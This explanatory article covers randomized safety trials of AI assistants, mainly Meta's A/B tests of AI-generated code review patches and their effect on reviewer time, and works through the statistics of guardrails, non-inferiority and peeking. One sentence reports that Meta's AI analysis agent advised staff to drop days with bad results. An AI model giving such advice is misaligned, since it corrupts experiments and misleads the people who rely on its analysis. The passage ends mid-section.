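# Randomized safety trials of AI assistants: measuring their effect on expert speed and human oversight, and where the method fails

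## What is a randomized safety trial?

A randomized safety trial is an experiment that checks whether a change has unwanted side effects. Experimenters randomly choose which cases get the change, leave the rest as they were, and compare the two groups on outcomes the change might harm. Medical researchers run such trials on drugs, and technology companies run them on software, including AI assistants that work alongside skilled staff. In late 2024, Meta used one to check whether AI-written fixes were slowing down the engineers who review its code. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) reported that the fixes did slow reviewers down.

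Maddila and colleagues use "safety" narrowly to refer to side effects on the work process, and their three safety metrics all measure how long a code review takes. None of them measures AI safety in the usual sense of preventing harm by AI systems, or the number of errors that reviewers catch. Experimenters can use the same design to measure other outcomes, including how well people check an AI system's work.

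In a trial of this kind, some people get access to AI, others do not, and the researchers measure outcomes for both groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls this an "AI evaluation RCT" (randomized controlled trial). The more familiar benchmark scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions.

### Code review at Meta

In code review, a second engineer examines a change to a program before it takes effect. The proposed change is called a diff at Meta and usually a pull request elsewhere. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. The diff's author writes a summary and a test plan, then picks one or more reviewers, or a whole team, often from a list the software suggests. The reviewers are notified by e-mail or chat, read the changed lines, and leave comments and questions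 beside them. The author replies with a revised version, sometimes over several rounds. Once at least one reviewer accepts the diff, it goes on to further testing and then into production. According to Maddila and colleagues, half of all reviews finish within about 2.5 hours and about three quarters within a day.

Meta (2022) described human review as a rule without exceptions, but the rule has since loosened. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that automatically reviews low-risk diffs and can merge some of them without a human reviewer. It had merged more than 331,000 diffs by the time the paper was written. Meta built RADAR because reviewers were short of time. The number of diffs per developer had risen 51% in a year, mostly because of AI agents, while the share reviewed within 24 hours was falling. A tool that adds even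 a few per cent to the time each review takes makes the queue for review longer.

### Why chance assignment allows a causal reading

Suppose Meta wants to know whether a new tool lengthens reviews. Each diff has two possible review times: $Y_i(1)$, the hours diff $i$ would take with the tool, and $Y_i(0)$, the hours it would take without. Statisticians call these the diff's potential outcomes. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces the notation to Jerzy Neyman in 1923. The tool's effect on the diff is the difference between the two times. Nobody can observe that difference, because each diff goes through review either with the tool or without it. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) quotes Paul Holland's name for this obstacle, the "fundamental problem of causal inference".

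What a trial can estimate is the average treatment effect over all $N$ diffs:

$$\text{ATE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\bigr)$$

Four invented diffs show how. The table lists both potential outcomes of each, which no real experimenter could see.

| Diff | Hours without the tool | Hours with the tool | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 8 | +2 |
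| D | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| Mean | 5.5 | 6.5 | +1 |

The tool adds an hour on average. If the engineers instead choose when to use it, and use it only for the small diffs, A and B, those diffs average 3.5 hours and the rest average 8. The tool then seems to save 4.5 hours, because the comparison mixes up the effect of the tool with the size of the diffs.

If chance picks the two diffs that get the tool, there are six equally likely draws. The difference between the two group means is −4.5 if A and B get the tool, −1.5 for A and C, +2 for A and D, 0 for B and C, +3.5 for B and D, and +6.5 for C and D. These six numbers average +1, the true effect. Random assignment therefore gives the right answer on average, though a single draw from four diffs can be badly wrong. A larger sample makes large errors less likely. With tens of thousands of diffs, the two groups have nearly the same mix of large and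 small diffs, easy and hard ones, Monday's and Friday's, and those that differ in ways nobody thought to record. An analyst working from past records would have to measure each of these factors and adjust for it.

### A/B tests, goals and guardrails

Software companies call a randomized experiment on a live product an A/B test. Some units get the old version (A) and the rest get the new one (B). Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, trace the method to the same early twentieth-century statistics that led to medical trials. They report that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft run over 20,000 experiments a year. They say the companies test so much because about two thirds of the promising ideas they built failed to improve the metric they targeted.

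A safety trial is an A/B test that mainly examines guardrail metrics, the outcomes that a change must not worsen. Maddila and colleagues call theirs safety metrics. A goal metric is an outcome that the change should improve. For example, Meta's code review team wanted to reduce TimeInReview, the time that a diff waits for or is under review. Reviewers could reduce it by approving diffs they had barely read, so the team added a guardrail metric that measures how long reviewers actually have the diff open. This time would fall if rubber-stamping spread. The team called the metric "Eyeball Time", and later papers call it TimeSpent.

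### Chance, p-values and confidence intervals

Two groups will almost always differ a little by luck. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the change being tested had no effect. In the draw where diffs C and D got the tool, the experimenter sees times of 2 and 4 hours without it and 8 and 11 hours with it, an average difference of 6.5 hours. If the tool had no effect on any diff, the four times would have been 2, 4, 8 and 11 whichever diffs received it, and the six possible draws would give differences of 6.5, 2.5, 0.5, −0.5, −2.5 and −6.5. Two of the six are at least as far from zero as the observed 6.5, so the p-value is 2/6, or 0.33. With two diffs in each group, the p-value can never fall below a third, however strong the effect.

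Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Kohavi and colleagues describe a simple check, the A/A test, in which both groups get the identical version. About 5% of metrics should still come out significant, all of them false alarms. With twenty unrelated metrics, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A cutoff of 0.01 lowers that chance to 18%, and Rigby and colleagues use this cutoff because they test several outcomes at once.

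Checking results repeatedly, like measuring many outcomes, raises the chance of a false positive. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) argues that teams should base launch decisions on metrics, success criteria and a duration they fixed before the experiment began. One recent reason is that Meta's own AI agent for analysing experiments advised staff, in some sessions, to drop the days with bad results.

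A confidence interval is a range of values around the estimate that also indicates how large the effect could be. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true effect in 95% of repeated trials. When the interval includes zero, the result is not significant at the 0.05 level, but this does not show that there is no effect. For example, an interval from −1% to +6% includes zero but is also consistent with a 6% slowdown.

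The distinction matters more for guardrails than for goals, because the experimenter hopes to see no worsening in a guardrail, and a trial that is too small will almost always show none. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends two tests for each guardrail. One checks whether the metric has worsened. The other, a non-inferiority test, checks whether a worsening larger than a margin fixed in advance can be ruled out. Using both protects against a margin that is too generous. For example, with a margin of 10%, a confidence interval for a worsening of 2% to 6% passes the non-inferiority test, even though the metric has clearly worsened.

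### Three ordinary trials

Rigby and colleagues' trials of Meta's list of suggested reviewers are an everyday example of the method. In spring 2022 they tested a new recommendation model on 82,000 diffs, using the old model for half and the new one for the other half. With the new model, one of the top three suggested people took part in the review 73% of the time, up from 59%, and the slowest lists appeared in 0.3 seconds instead of more than four. Neither guardrail metric changed detectably (p = 0.33 for TimeInReview, 0.58 for TimeSpent). Meta gave the new model to everyone that summer.

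A workload trial with 28,000 authors followed in winter 2023. The new version reordered the five suggested names so that less busy reviewers came first. A replay of 1.2 million past reviews had predicted that the workload of the top-ranked reviewer would fall by 73% and that the accuracy of the top suggestion would drop by 21 percentage points. In the live trial, workload fell by 18% and accuracy by about 5 points. Authors looked further down the list when the first name was a poor fit, which a replay of old data could not capture. Clicks on the top name, a guardrail metric that the team did not want to see fall, dropped by 10 points. People at Meta can overrule a guardrail, and they launched the change because total clicks and review times showed no significant change.

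The last trial, in spring 2023, addressed the bystander effect, the tendency of people in a group to leave a task to someone else. It covered 12,500 authors and only the diffs they had sent to a team without naming an individual. The new version of the software assigned each diff to one of the top three recommended reviewers, picked at random. TimeInReview, the goal metric in this trial, fell by 11.6%, with no significant change in TimeSpent (p = 0.37). One engineer objected that a named assignment would take time away from other diffs, but Rigby and colleagues found no significant change in review time for diffs that already had a named reviewer.

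Rigby and colleagues liken their guardrails to the side effects that doctors record in a drug trial. If a guardrail worsens, Meta can stop the experiment early or withhold the change from the rest of the company. At the companies that Kohavi and colleagues describe, software compares the groups every few minutes and automatically shuts an experiment down when a key metric degrades too far.

Rigby and colleagues say that participants could not tell which version they had, because the page looked the same in both groups, and so could not deliberately behave differently. This is convincing for the two trials that only changed or reordered a list of names. It is less convincing for the bystander trial, where a named person appeared on a diff that would otherwise have shown only a team. Meta also could not hide the treatment in its trial of AI patches, because the patches were visible.

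The trials also differ in what Meta randomized. In the 2022 trial, the software randomized each diff separately, so one author could get the old list and the new one on the same day. This is called a crossover design. Most authors contribute to both groups, which keeps a few unusual authors from skewing the comparison, and there are many units. But an author who sees both versions may carry habits over from one to the other. In the workload and bystander trials, Meta randomly assigned each author to one group for the whole trial, which is called a parallel design. Each author then sees only one version, much as after a full launch. But there are fewer units, and one author's diffs resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of diffs from different people. Neither design separates the reviewers, who may handle diffs from both groups on the same day.

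### The medical model

Maddila and colleagues model their safety trials on those in medicine. Most drug trials collect safety data alongside other data. According to *Step 3* from the FDA, the US drug regulator, Phase 3 trials test whether a drug works, but they also supply most of the evidence on side effects because they follow 300 to 3,000 volunteers for one to four years. A trial of that size can miss rare harms, so regulators sometimes order larger trials with harm as the main outcome.

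A set of asthma trials illustrates the method. Long-acting beta agonists are drugs that relax the muscles around the airways, but patients who take them alone face a higher risk of dying from asthma. In 2011 the FDA required manufacturers to test whether the danger remains when patients also take an inhaled steroid. FDA (2017) reviewed four trials with 41,297 patients, who took either the combination or the steroid alone for 26 weeks. The main outcome was a hospital stay, a breathing tube or a death due to asthma. Each of the three trials in adults and adolescents had to rule out a doubling of the risk, and each did. In the pooled data from those three, 116 of 17,537 patients on the combination had such an event, against 105 of 17,552 on the steroid alone. The estimated risk was 1.10 times as high on the combination, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.44. That range excludes a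 doubling but includes anything from a 15% reduction to a 44% increase, and the FDA noted that the trials were not designed to show that there was no increase at all. It judged the evidence good enough to remove its strongest warning from the combined medicines.

Like the asthma trials, Meta's trials use random assignment and a control group, and they check for harm. The harm is far milder, minutes of an engineer's time instead of hospital stays. Meta's trials are also less strict about ruling out harm, which is where the asthma trials were strictest. Rigby and colleagues tested whether review time had changed, but they did not set a margin of increase that the data had to rule out.

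Maddila and colleagues see one advantage over medicine, which is that Meta can keep monitoring every review after a trial ends, while doctors cannot monitor the whole population. They overstate the contrast a little, because drug regulators also run trials after approval and collect reports of side effects. But those reports depend on someone submitting them, while Meta's software logs each review automatically. Continued monitoring has no control group, so once everyone has the new version, a slow drift in review times could have many causes.

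### What the method assumes

The table of four diffs gave each diff exactly two possible review times, which assumes that only a diff's own access to the tool can change its review time. Donald Rubin named this the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA, in 1980. It requires that one unit's treatment does not change another unit's outcome (no interference) and that the treatment does not come in hidden versions with different effects. Vaccines violate the first part, as *Causal Inference* (2025) points out, because a person's chance of infection also depends on whether the neighbours are vaccinated. For trials of AI, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists spillovers within teams and model updates during the study among the threats.

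A randomized trial of an AI assistant and the experts who use it relies on three assumptions. First, the units must be independent, meaning that giving the assistant to one case or person does not change the results for the others. Second, the people and the AI model must behave during the trial as they will afterwards. Third, the effects that matter must appear before the trial ends, which for most A/B tests means within a few weeks.

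## What did Meta's trial of AI patches find, and how strong is the evidence?

Many code review comments ask for a small, specific change, such as checking that a key exists in a dictionary before using it. In 2024 Meta built a tool called MetaMateCR that turns such a comment into a patch, a ready-made edit that the code's author can accept with a click. The reviewer still writes the comment, and the author still decides what goes into the code. Meta wanted the tool to save authors time, and Maddila and colleagues ran two safety trials to check that it did not slow reviewers down.

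The tool first uses a language model to separate comments that call for a code change from questions and general remarks. In a test on 240 comments that people had labelled, 81% of the comments the model marked as actionable were actionable, and it found 92% of all the actionable ones. For each actionable comment, the tool sends the source file, the comment and the relevant lines to a model that writes the edit. Meta's software then builds the edited program and runs tests and linters, which are programs that flag likely mistakes and breaches of style. The patch appears under the comment if it passes these checks; otherwise, it appears only if the reviewer explicitly approves it.

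In both safety trials, the patches came from GPT-4o, a public OpenAI model that was not trained on Meta's internal code. In an offline test on 206 past comments, 59% of GPT-4o's patches produced exactly the same file as the human engineer's. This measure is strict, since a different variable name counts as a miss, but some misses were real weaknesses. For example, GPT-4o called outdated PHP functions where Meta's engineers use faster ones from Hack, the language Meta developed from PHP.

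### The first trial and the rollback

The first trial ran from 17 October to 21 November 2024. Authors and reviewers in the treatment group saw the patches, while the control group had no AI patches. TimeInReview rose by 5.5% (p = 0.029) and TimeSpent by 6.7% (p far below 0.001). WallClock, the time from publication to closure, rose by 3.0%, which was not significant (p = 0.095). Meta withdrew the tool and investigated.

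For a review that takes the median 2.5 hours, a 5.5% increase is about eight minutes, some of it waiting time. WallClock also includes the time authors spend on fixes, so it helps show whether reviewers or authors lost the time. If review makes up about 55% of the total and authors' time did not change, a 5.5% rise in review time would raise the total by 3.0%. Maddila and colleagues interpret the figures as showing that the patches slowed reviewers and left authors unaffected. This is disappointing for a tool meant to speed authors up, although neither trial measured authors' time separately.

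The investigation combined an analysis of the data with feedback from engineers. Reviews took longer when more patches were on display, even if the reviewer only looked at them and neither approved nor rejected any. Engineers said they felt compelled to read and vet every patch before accepting a diff. The reviewers had taken on a second job, checking the AI's answers to their own comments. Much of this work led nowhere, because authors applied only about a fifth of the patches they saw. (Meta's count misses some patches that authors reworked after pasting them in.)

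The data analysis is weaker evidence for this explanation than it first appears. Diffs with many patches also have many review comments, and such diffs take longer with or without AI. A fair comparison would need control diffs with equally many actionable comments, and Maddila and colleagues do not describe one. The engineers' own accounts are more direct evidence. The finding that patches lengthened reviews would stand even if the explanation were wrong, because it rests on random assignment.

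### The second trial

Meta then changed the display. Authors still saw each patch, but reviewers saw it collapsed and had to open it to read it. The second trial began on 22 November, again with GPT-4o patches in one group and no AI in the other. This time TimeInReview was 0.42% higher with the patches (p = 0.86), TimeSpent 1.24% higher (p = 0.66) and WallClock 0.26% higher (p = 0.67). Maddila and colleagues concluded that the new display was safe and "did not have any regressions".

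Authors applied a patch for 10.71% of actionable comments in the first trial and 10.53% in the second (p = 0.75). Hiding the patches from reviewers therefore seems to have done little to reduce the tool's usefulness.

According to Maddila and colleagues, a similar tool at Google uses the opposite arrangement, showing each AI fix to the reviewer first and to the author only after the reviewer approves it. Google reported how often reviewers approve fixes and authors apply them, but not how much review time the extra step takes. Meta's first trial suggests that the extra time could be substantial.

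After the trials, Meta replaced GPT-4o with two of its own Llama models, further trained on past comments and fixes. The first went to all engineers from 18 December 2024 to 14 January 2025, and the second from 1 February to 2 March. Acceptance rose to 16.13% of actionable comments with the first model and 19.75% with the second. Neither rollout had a control group, because Meta wanted every engineer to have the best available model immediately. Maddila and colleagues report no regressions in the guardrail metrics during the rollouts, but they give no figures. Without a control group, they could only compare review times with those of other weeks, and the first rollout ran through Christmas and New Year. The only randomized evidence on review time therefore concerns GPT-4o, the model Meta replaced.

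### Gaps in the published account

Maddila and colleagues do not report how many diffs or engineers either safety trial included, or whether Meta randomized diffs, authors or reviewers. Rigby and colleagues reported both facts for Meta's earlier trials of reviewer recommendations, so company secrecy probably does not explain the omission.

If Meta randomized authors but analysed their diffs as independent, the true uncertainty is larger than the published p-values imply. If it were 20% larger, the p-value for TimeInReview in the first trial would rise from 0.029 to about 0.07.

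The acceptance rates, which differed by 0.18 percentage points with a p-value of 0.75, give a rough idea of the trials' size. If the two trials' treatment groups were equally large, each would have had about 6,000 to 7,000 actionable comments. But Maddila and colleagues also report that authors applied 19.90% of displayed patches in the first trial and 21.27% in the second, with a p-value of 0.56. That would imply fewer than 1,000 displayed patches per trial, which is inconsistent with the first p-value. From the published rates, about half of all actionable comments led to a displayed patch, so each trial should have had more than 3,000 displayed patches, and the second p-value should have been about 0.2.

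It is also unclear which diffs the averages cover. If only a quarter of the diffs in the treatment group showed a patch, an average slowdown of 5.5% across the whole group would mean a slowdown of 22% on those diffs.

Some numbers in the text differ from those in the tables:

- For TimeSpent in the first trial, the results table has 6.7% with a p-value far below 0.001. The text has 5.5% and p = 0.029, the same pair of numbers as for TimeInReview, which looks like a copying slip.
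- The second trial ends on 20 December in the table of experiments and on 18 December in the text. The earlier date is more plausible, because on 18 December Meta gave its own model to everyone, and after that there was no control group.
- The share of displayed patches that authors applied in the first trial is 19.90% in the table and 18.90% in the text.
- The introduction puts the acceptance rate for GPT-4o at 13%, while the results section has rates below 11%.

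Most of these discrepancies are small, but the one in TimeSpent affects how strong the case for the rollback was, for reasons given in the discussion of multiple guardrails below.

Finally, because Maddila and colleagues measured only time, their figures cannot show whether the longer reviews were better or worse ones.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

The second trial's p-values are all far above 0.05, but this doesn't prove that the collapsed patches did no harm. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* lists treating a nonsignificant result as proof of no effect as one of those mistakes. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, found the same mistake in large projects that repeat published experiments. Some of these projects counted a replication as successful if neither the original study nor the repeat found a significant effect,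 a test that almost any pair of studies passes if their samples are small enough.

Maddila and colleagues publish no confidence intervals, but *The thresholds for statistical and clinical significance* points out that one can derive an interval from the estimate and the p-value. The intervals below use this method and assume that the estimates follow a normal distribution.

Each p-value corresponds to a number $z$, the distance of the estimate from zero in standard errors. (The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate.) Dividing the estimate by $z$ therefore recovers the standard error, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side:

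$$\text{SE} = \frac{\text{estimate}}{z}, \qquad \text{interval} = \text{estimate} \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$$

For TimeInReview in the second trial, p = 0.86 corresponds to $z$ = 0.176. The standard error is 0.42 / 0.176, or about 2.4 percentage points, and the interval runs from −4.2% to +5.1%. Because the published p-value is rounded, each limit could be off by about 0.2 points.

| Metric | Trial 1 estimate | Trial 1 interval (approx.) | Trial 2 estimate | Trial 2 interval (approx.) |
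|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeInReview | +5.5% | +0.6% to +10.4% | +0.42% | −4.2% to +5.1% |
| TimeSpent | +6.7% | +2.7% to +10.7%, or narrower | +1.24% | −4.3% to +6.8% |
| WallClock | +3.0% | −0.5% to +6.5% | +0.26% | −0.9% to +1.5% |

For TimeSpent in the first trial, the published p-value is only an upper bound, so the table has the widest interval that fits it.

The second trial's results are compatible with patches that speed reviews up by 4% or slow them down by 5%. The first trial's estimated slowdown lies just outside the second trial's interval for TimeInReview (5.5%) and just inside the one for TimeSpent (6.7%). So the second trial comes close to excluding a slowdown as large as the first trial's, but it provides very little evidence on whether there is a slowdown half that size.

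The second trial could have missed a real slowdown. With a standard error of 2.4 points, it would have found a significant result about 64% of the time if the real slowdown in TimeInReview were 5.5%, and about 13% of the time if it were 2%. Experimenters usually want this chance, called the trial's power, to be at least 80%, which the second trial reached only for slowdowns of about 6.7% or more.

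The interval for WallClock in the second trial is suspiciously narrow. Its standard error is about a third of the first trial's, which would normally take nine times as much data. The second trial cannot have been nine times as large, because the standard error for TimeInReview hardly changed. Maddila and colleagues do not explain the difference, and one of the published numbers may be a misprint. If the interval is correct, the patches shortened the time from publication to closure by at most 0.9%, which is a poor result for the tool's original purpose.

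The same calculation gives a result more favorable to Meta on acceptance. The change from 10.71% to 10.53% has an interval from about −1.3 to +0.9 percentage points, which excludes a large drop in authors' use of the patches. However, the two rates come from different weeks, so this comparison is not randomized.

### Did the new display make the difference?

The first trial found a significant slowdown and the second did not, but this does not establish that the new display helped, because the difference between the two results may be due to chance. *Interaction effect* recommends testing such a difference directly rather than inferring it from two separate tests.

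For TimeInReview, the two estimates differ by 5.5 − 0.42 = 5.08 points. The trials covered different weeks, so their errors are roughly independent, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{2.52^2 + 2.38^2} \approx 3.47$$

Dividing 5.08 by 3.47 gives $z$ ≈ 1.5 and a p-value of about 0.14, so the two trials do not differ significantly. The interval for the difference runs from −1.7 to +11.9 points, so the new display may have removed the whole slowdown or made no difference.

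The difference between the two trials is closer to significant for TimeSpent. The two estimates differ by 5.46 points, and the p-value for that difference is between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on how far below 0.001 the first trial's p-value was. Even if the first trial's estimate had no error, the noise in the second would keep the difference just short of significance.

The "winner's curse" is another reason to expect a smaller estimate in the second trial, whatever the display. As Schultzberg (2026) explains in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, when a small trial produces a significant result, the estimate is usually too large. In Meta's first trial, an estimate for TimeInReview had to be above 4.9% to be significant. If the true slowdown had been 3%, any significant estimate of it would have been too large, and a second trial of the same display would probably have produced a smaller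 one.

A single trial with three groups (no patches, visible patches and collapsed patches) would have answered the question more directly, because it would have randomized the displays as well as the patches and run all three groups over the same weeks. Meta's first trial ended a week before Thanksgiving, and its second ran through the holiday. That does not bias either trial, because both groups in each trial worked through the same days, but it could affect a comparison between the two trials.

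### Non-inferiority tests

The ordinary test starts from the assumption that the patches have no effect and rejects it only if the data contradict it. That is the wrong starting point when the aim is to show that something is harmless, because harmlessness is then the claim that needs proof.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden. The experimenter first chooses a margin $M$, the largest worsening that would still be acceptable. If $\delta$ is the true percentage increase in review time, the test starts from the assumption that the harm is at least that large and asks whether the data contradict that:

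$$H_0: \delta \ge M \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: \delta < M$$

The change passes if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval lies below $M$. A small, noisy trial has a wide interval and will usually fail. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends a two-sided version, the equivalence test, to biologists who want to show that an effect is too small to matter. For review time, only the upper side matters, because nobody would object to faster reviews of the same quality.

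The outcome of Meta's second trial depends on the margin. The upper limits on the slowdown are 5.1% for TimeInReview and 6.8% for TimeSpent. Both metrics fail with a margin of 2%, because the data do not rule out a larger slowdown, but pass with a margin of 8%. WallClock passes at either margin, if one trusts its narrow interval.

The right margin depends on how much harm the delay does. If 10,000 engineers each spend an hour a day on reviews, a 2% slowdown adds 200 working hours a day and an 8% slowdown adds 800. A margin of 8% seems too generous, because Meta withdrew the tool over a slowdown of 5.5%. With a margin of 5.5%, the second trial passes on TimeInReview but fails on TimeSpent, the metric that directly measures reviewers' effort.

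An experimenter who chose the margin only after seeing the upper limit of 6.8% could pick 7% and pass.

A strict margin requires a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of passing at a 2% margin when the patches have no effect, a trial would need a standard error of about 0.7 points for TimeInReview. The second trial's standard error was 2.4 points, so Meta would have needed about 11 times as much data. That would have meant running the four-week trial for ten months, unless Meta could have included more engineers or reduced the noise in some other way. A company could reasonably decide that a small change to an internal tool doesn't justify collecting that much data. It could then accurately say that the trial ruled out a slowdown of more than about 5% in TimeInReview, but not that the trial found the tool safe.

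### Repeated looks at the data

The p-values and intervals above are valid only if Meta analysed each trial once, at a time it had chosen in advance. Experimenters often look earlier and stop when they see a clear result, which is called peeking. With a 5% threshold, a second look brings the rate of false alarms closer to 10%, according to Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*. With ten looks, the rate exceeds 20%, according to *Profit over Proxies* (2025).

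Perini, Garrard and colleagues, who work on Meta's experiments, write in *Let Them Peek* (2026) that experimenters at the company frequently "peek", monitoring results and stopping tests early. *Bayesian Predictive Probabilities for Online Experimentation* (2025), also from Meta, attributes the habit to limited testing resources, because teams want to end hopeless experiments and act on obvious successes using as few of those resources as possible.

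The trial dates suggest that Maddila and colleagues looked at the data before the first trial ended, though they do not mention doing so. The second trial began the day after the first ended. Before the second could start, Meta had to withdraw the tool, analyse the data, collect engineers' opinions and redesign the display. This is hard to do overnight, so the team had probably seen the slowdown while the first trial was still running.

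If the team checked the results once a week for five weeks and was ready to act on any p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false alarm on one metric was about 14%. The TimeInReview result (p = 0.029) is then weaker evidence than it seems. The TimeSpent result would still be significant after correcting for the repeated checks, provided the number in the table is the correct one.

Frequent checks for harm do not weaken the second trial's result in the same way, because extra checks make an alarm more likely and there was none. The trial seems to have ended because the next model was ready, which is a harmless reason. It would be a problem if Meta had stopped it because the numbers happened to look good that day.

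One way to allow for repeated looks at the data is a group sequential design, in which the experimenter sets a stricter threshold for each early look so that the risk of a false alarm over the whole trial stays at 5%. Spotify simulated trials with 14 looks and found that these designs kept to the 5% limit and detected a moderate effect at least 90% of the time, compared with 75% for the cruder method of dividing the threshold by the number of looks. The main drawback is that the experimenter must estimate the final sample size in advance. When the simulated trials exceeded that estimate by 50%, the false alarm rate rose to about 7%.

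Perini and colleagues developed a version for Meta and applied it to about 2,000 of the company's experiments, cutting their average duration from 14 days to about 8. They designed it to decide quickly whether a feature improves its goal metric, but stopping at 8 days instead of 14 leaves less data on the guardrail metrics and can make their confidence intervals up to a third wider. Perini and colleagues report that experiment owners often wait for the guardrail metrics to settle before they act on a signal to stop. They treat this delay as a flaw because it disrupts the design's error rates, and they suggest that an automated agent should enforce the stop. In a safety trial, the owners are right to wait, and planning for the guardrails from the start is a better solution than enforcing the stop.

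### Several guardrails at once

If Meta's three guardrail metrics were independent and each was tested at a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 14%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 1.7%.

Whether to apply the correction depends on whether the team is deciding to launch a change or to abandon it, a distinction drawn by Schultzberg, who works on Spotify's experimentation platform. If a change may launch only when every guardrail passes a non-inferiority test, the threshold needs no correction, because adding guardrails makes it harder for a harmful change to get through. The threshold does need correcting if the team will abandon a change when any one metric worsens, because each metric is another chance to abandon a good change by mistake.

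Meta's rollback was a decision of the second kind. At the corrected threshold of 0.017, TimeInReview (p = 0.029) is no longer significant, so the case for the rollback depends on TimeSpent, for which the table and the text give different p-values. The case is strong if the table is right, but if the text is right, no metric passes the threshold. The table is more likely to be right, since the text repeats the TimeInReview numbers. The rollback was a sensible precaution either way, because a false alarm would have delayed an optional feature by a few weeks, while a missed slowdown would have affected every reviewer.

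Spotify has published the rule it uses for launches. According to *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, a change launches only if it meets four conditions:

1. At least one success metric (Spotify's term for a goal metric) improves significantly.
2. Every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test.
3. No metric worsens significantly.
4. No quality check fails. One such check is whether the two groups have the planned relative sizes.

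Meta's safety trials had no goal metric to compare, because a control group without patches has no acceptance rate. Spotify runs similar experiments, which Schultzberg calls "rollouts", when a team already intends to launch a change and only wants to verify that nothing goes wrong. Rollouts measure only guardrails, and the change launches if all the non-inferiority tests pass. Under this rule, Meta's second trial meets the third condition, since nothing worsened significantly. It meets the second with a margin of 8% but not with a margin of 2%. Meta in effect applied only the third condition, which is easier to meet with a small trial.

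Requiring every guardrail to pass makes a harmless change more likely to fail. If each of three independent tests has an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, the chance that all three pass is 0.8³, or 51%. With ten tests, it is 11%. Meta's three metrics overlap, so the chance would fall less, but a cautious planner would still raise the power of each test to about 93% to keep the overall chance at 80%. For TimeInReview with a 2% margin, that would require about 17 times as much data as the second trial had, compared with 11 times at 80% power.

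Spotify is also stricter about experiments that find nothing. According to Spotify's *Beyond Winning*, the company counts a neutral result as informative only if the experiment had enough power on every metric, and otherwise records it as "no learning". By this standard, about 64% of Spotify's experiments produce learning, including those that reveal a harm. In the two divisions that run most of the experiments, only about 12% find an improvement. Meta's second trial had a 64% chance of detecting a 5.5% slowdown in TimeInReview. If that was the size of effect that mattered, and the required power was 80%, Spotify would have recorded the trial as "no learning".

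### The case for Meta's decision

That verdict would be too harsh, because the second trial was not the only evidence. Reviewers themselves had given Meta a plausible explanation for why reviews had slowed down. The new display removed the cause they named, because reviewers have no reason to vet a patch they don't see. Even without data from the second trial, anyone who accepts this explanation would have expected the slowdown to shrink.

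The data also support that expectation. Halsey recommends judging whether an effect is absent with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Under the same normal approximation as before, the second trial's result for TimeInReview is about ten times as probable if the collapsed patches have no effect as if they still slow reviews by 5.5%. For TimeSpent, the result is about six times as probable with no effect as with a slowdown of 6.7%. The two ratios can't simply be multiplied, because both metrics come from the same reviews. Together with a good explanation, this is fair evidence that the new display removed most of the original problem.

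By the same method, the data barely distinguish no effect from a slowdown of 2%. The ratio for TimeInReview is only about 1.2 in favour of no effect, and the TimeSpent data very slightly favour the slowdown. The trial therefore gives no reason to change the mind of someone who already expected a few reviewers to open the collapsed patches and lose a little time on them.

Meta's other safeguard was to keep monitoring review times and withdraw a model if they jumped, which made it less risky to launch on incomplete evidence. But monitoring without a control group detects only large or sudden changes. Adams and colleagues, who evaluated Meta's automated reviewer, partly made up for the lack of random assignment with a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Maddila and colleagues report no such comparison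 for their rollouts. A 20% rise in review time after a new model launched would have been obvious, but the rapid growth in the number of diffs would have hidden a 2% rise.

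## Do AI assistants slow experts in other trials?

Meta's trials timed reviewers, for whom the AI patches were extra reading. Most other trials time the people using the AI, and most of those trials have found that experts work faster with it. The best-known exception is an early 2025 trial of software developers by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had saved them time. METR started a new trial with newer tools that August, but by then enough developers disliked working without AI that METR considered the results unreliable.

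### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 regular contributors to open-source projects that averaged over a million lines of code. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real bugs and features to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task.

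On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI. METR paid them $150 an hour. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they spent on each task, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

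Every developer worked under both conditions, as in the crossover design of Meta's 2022 trial, so differences in skill between developers largely cancel out. The developers also defined each task before the coin flip. Otherwise AI could have changed what counted as a task, for instance by making it easy to split one job into three.

Becker and colleagues measured the percentage change in completion time:

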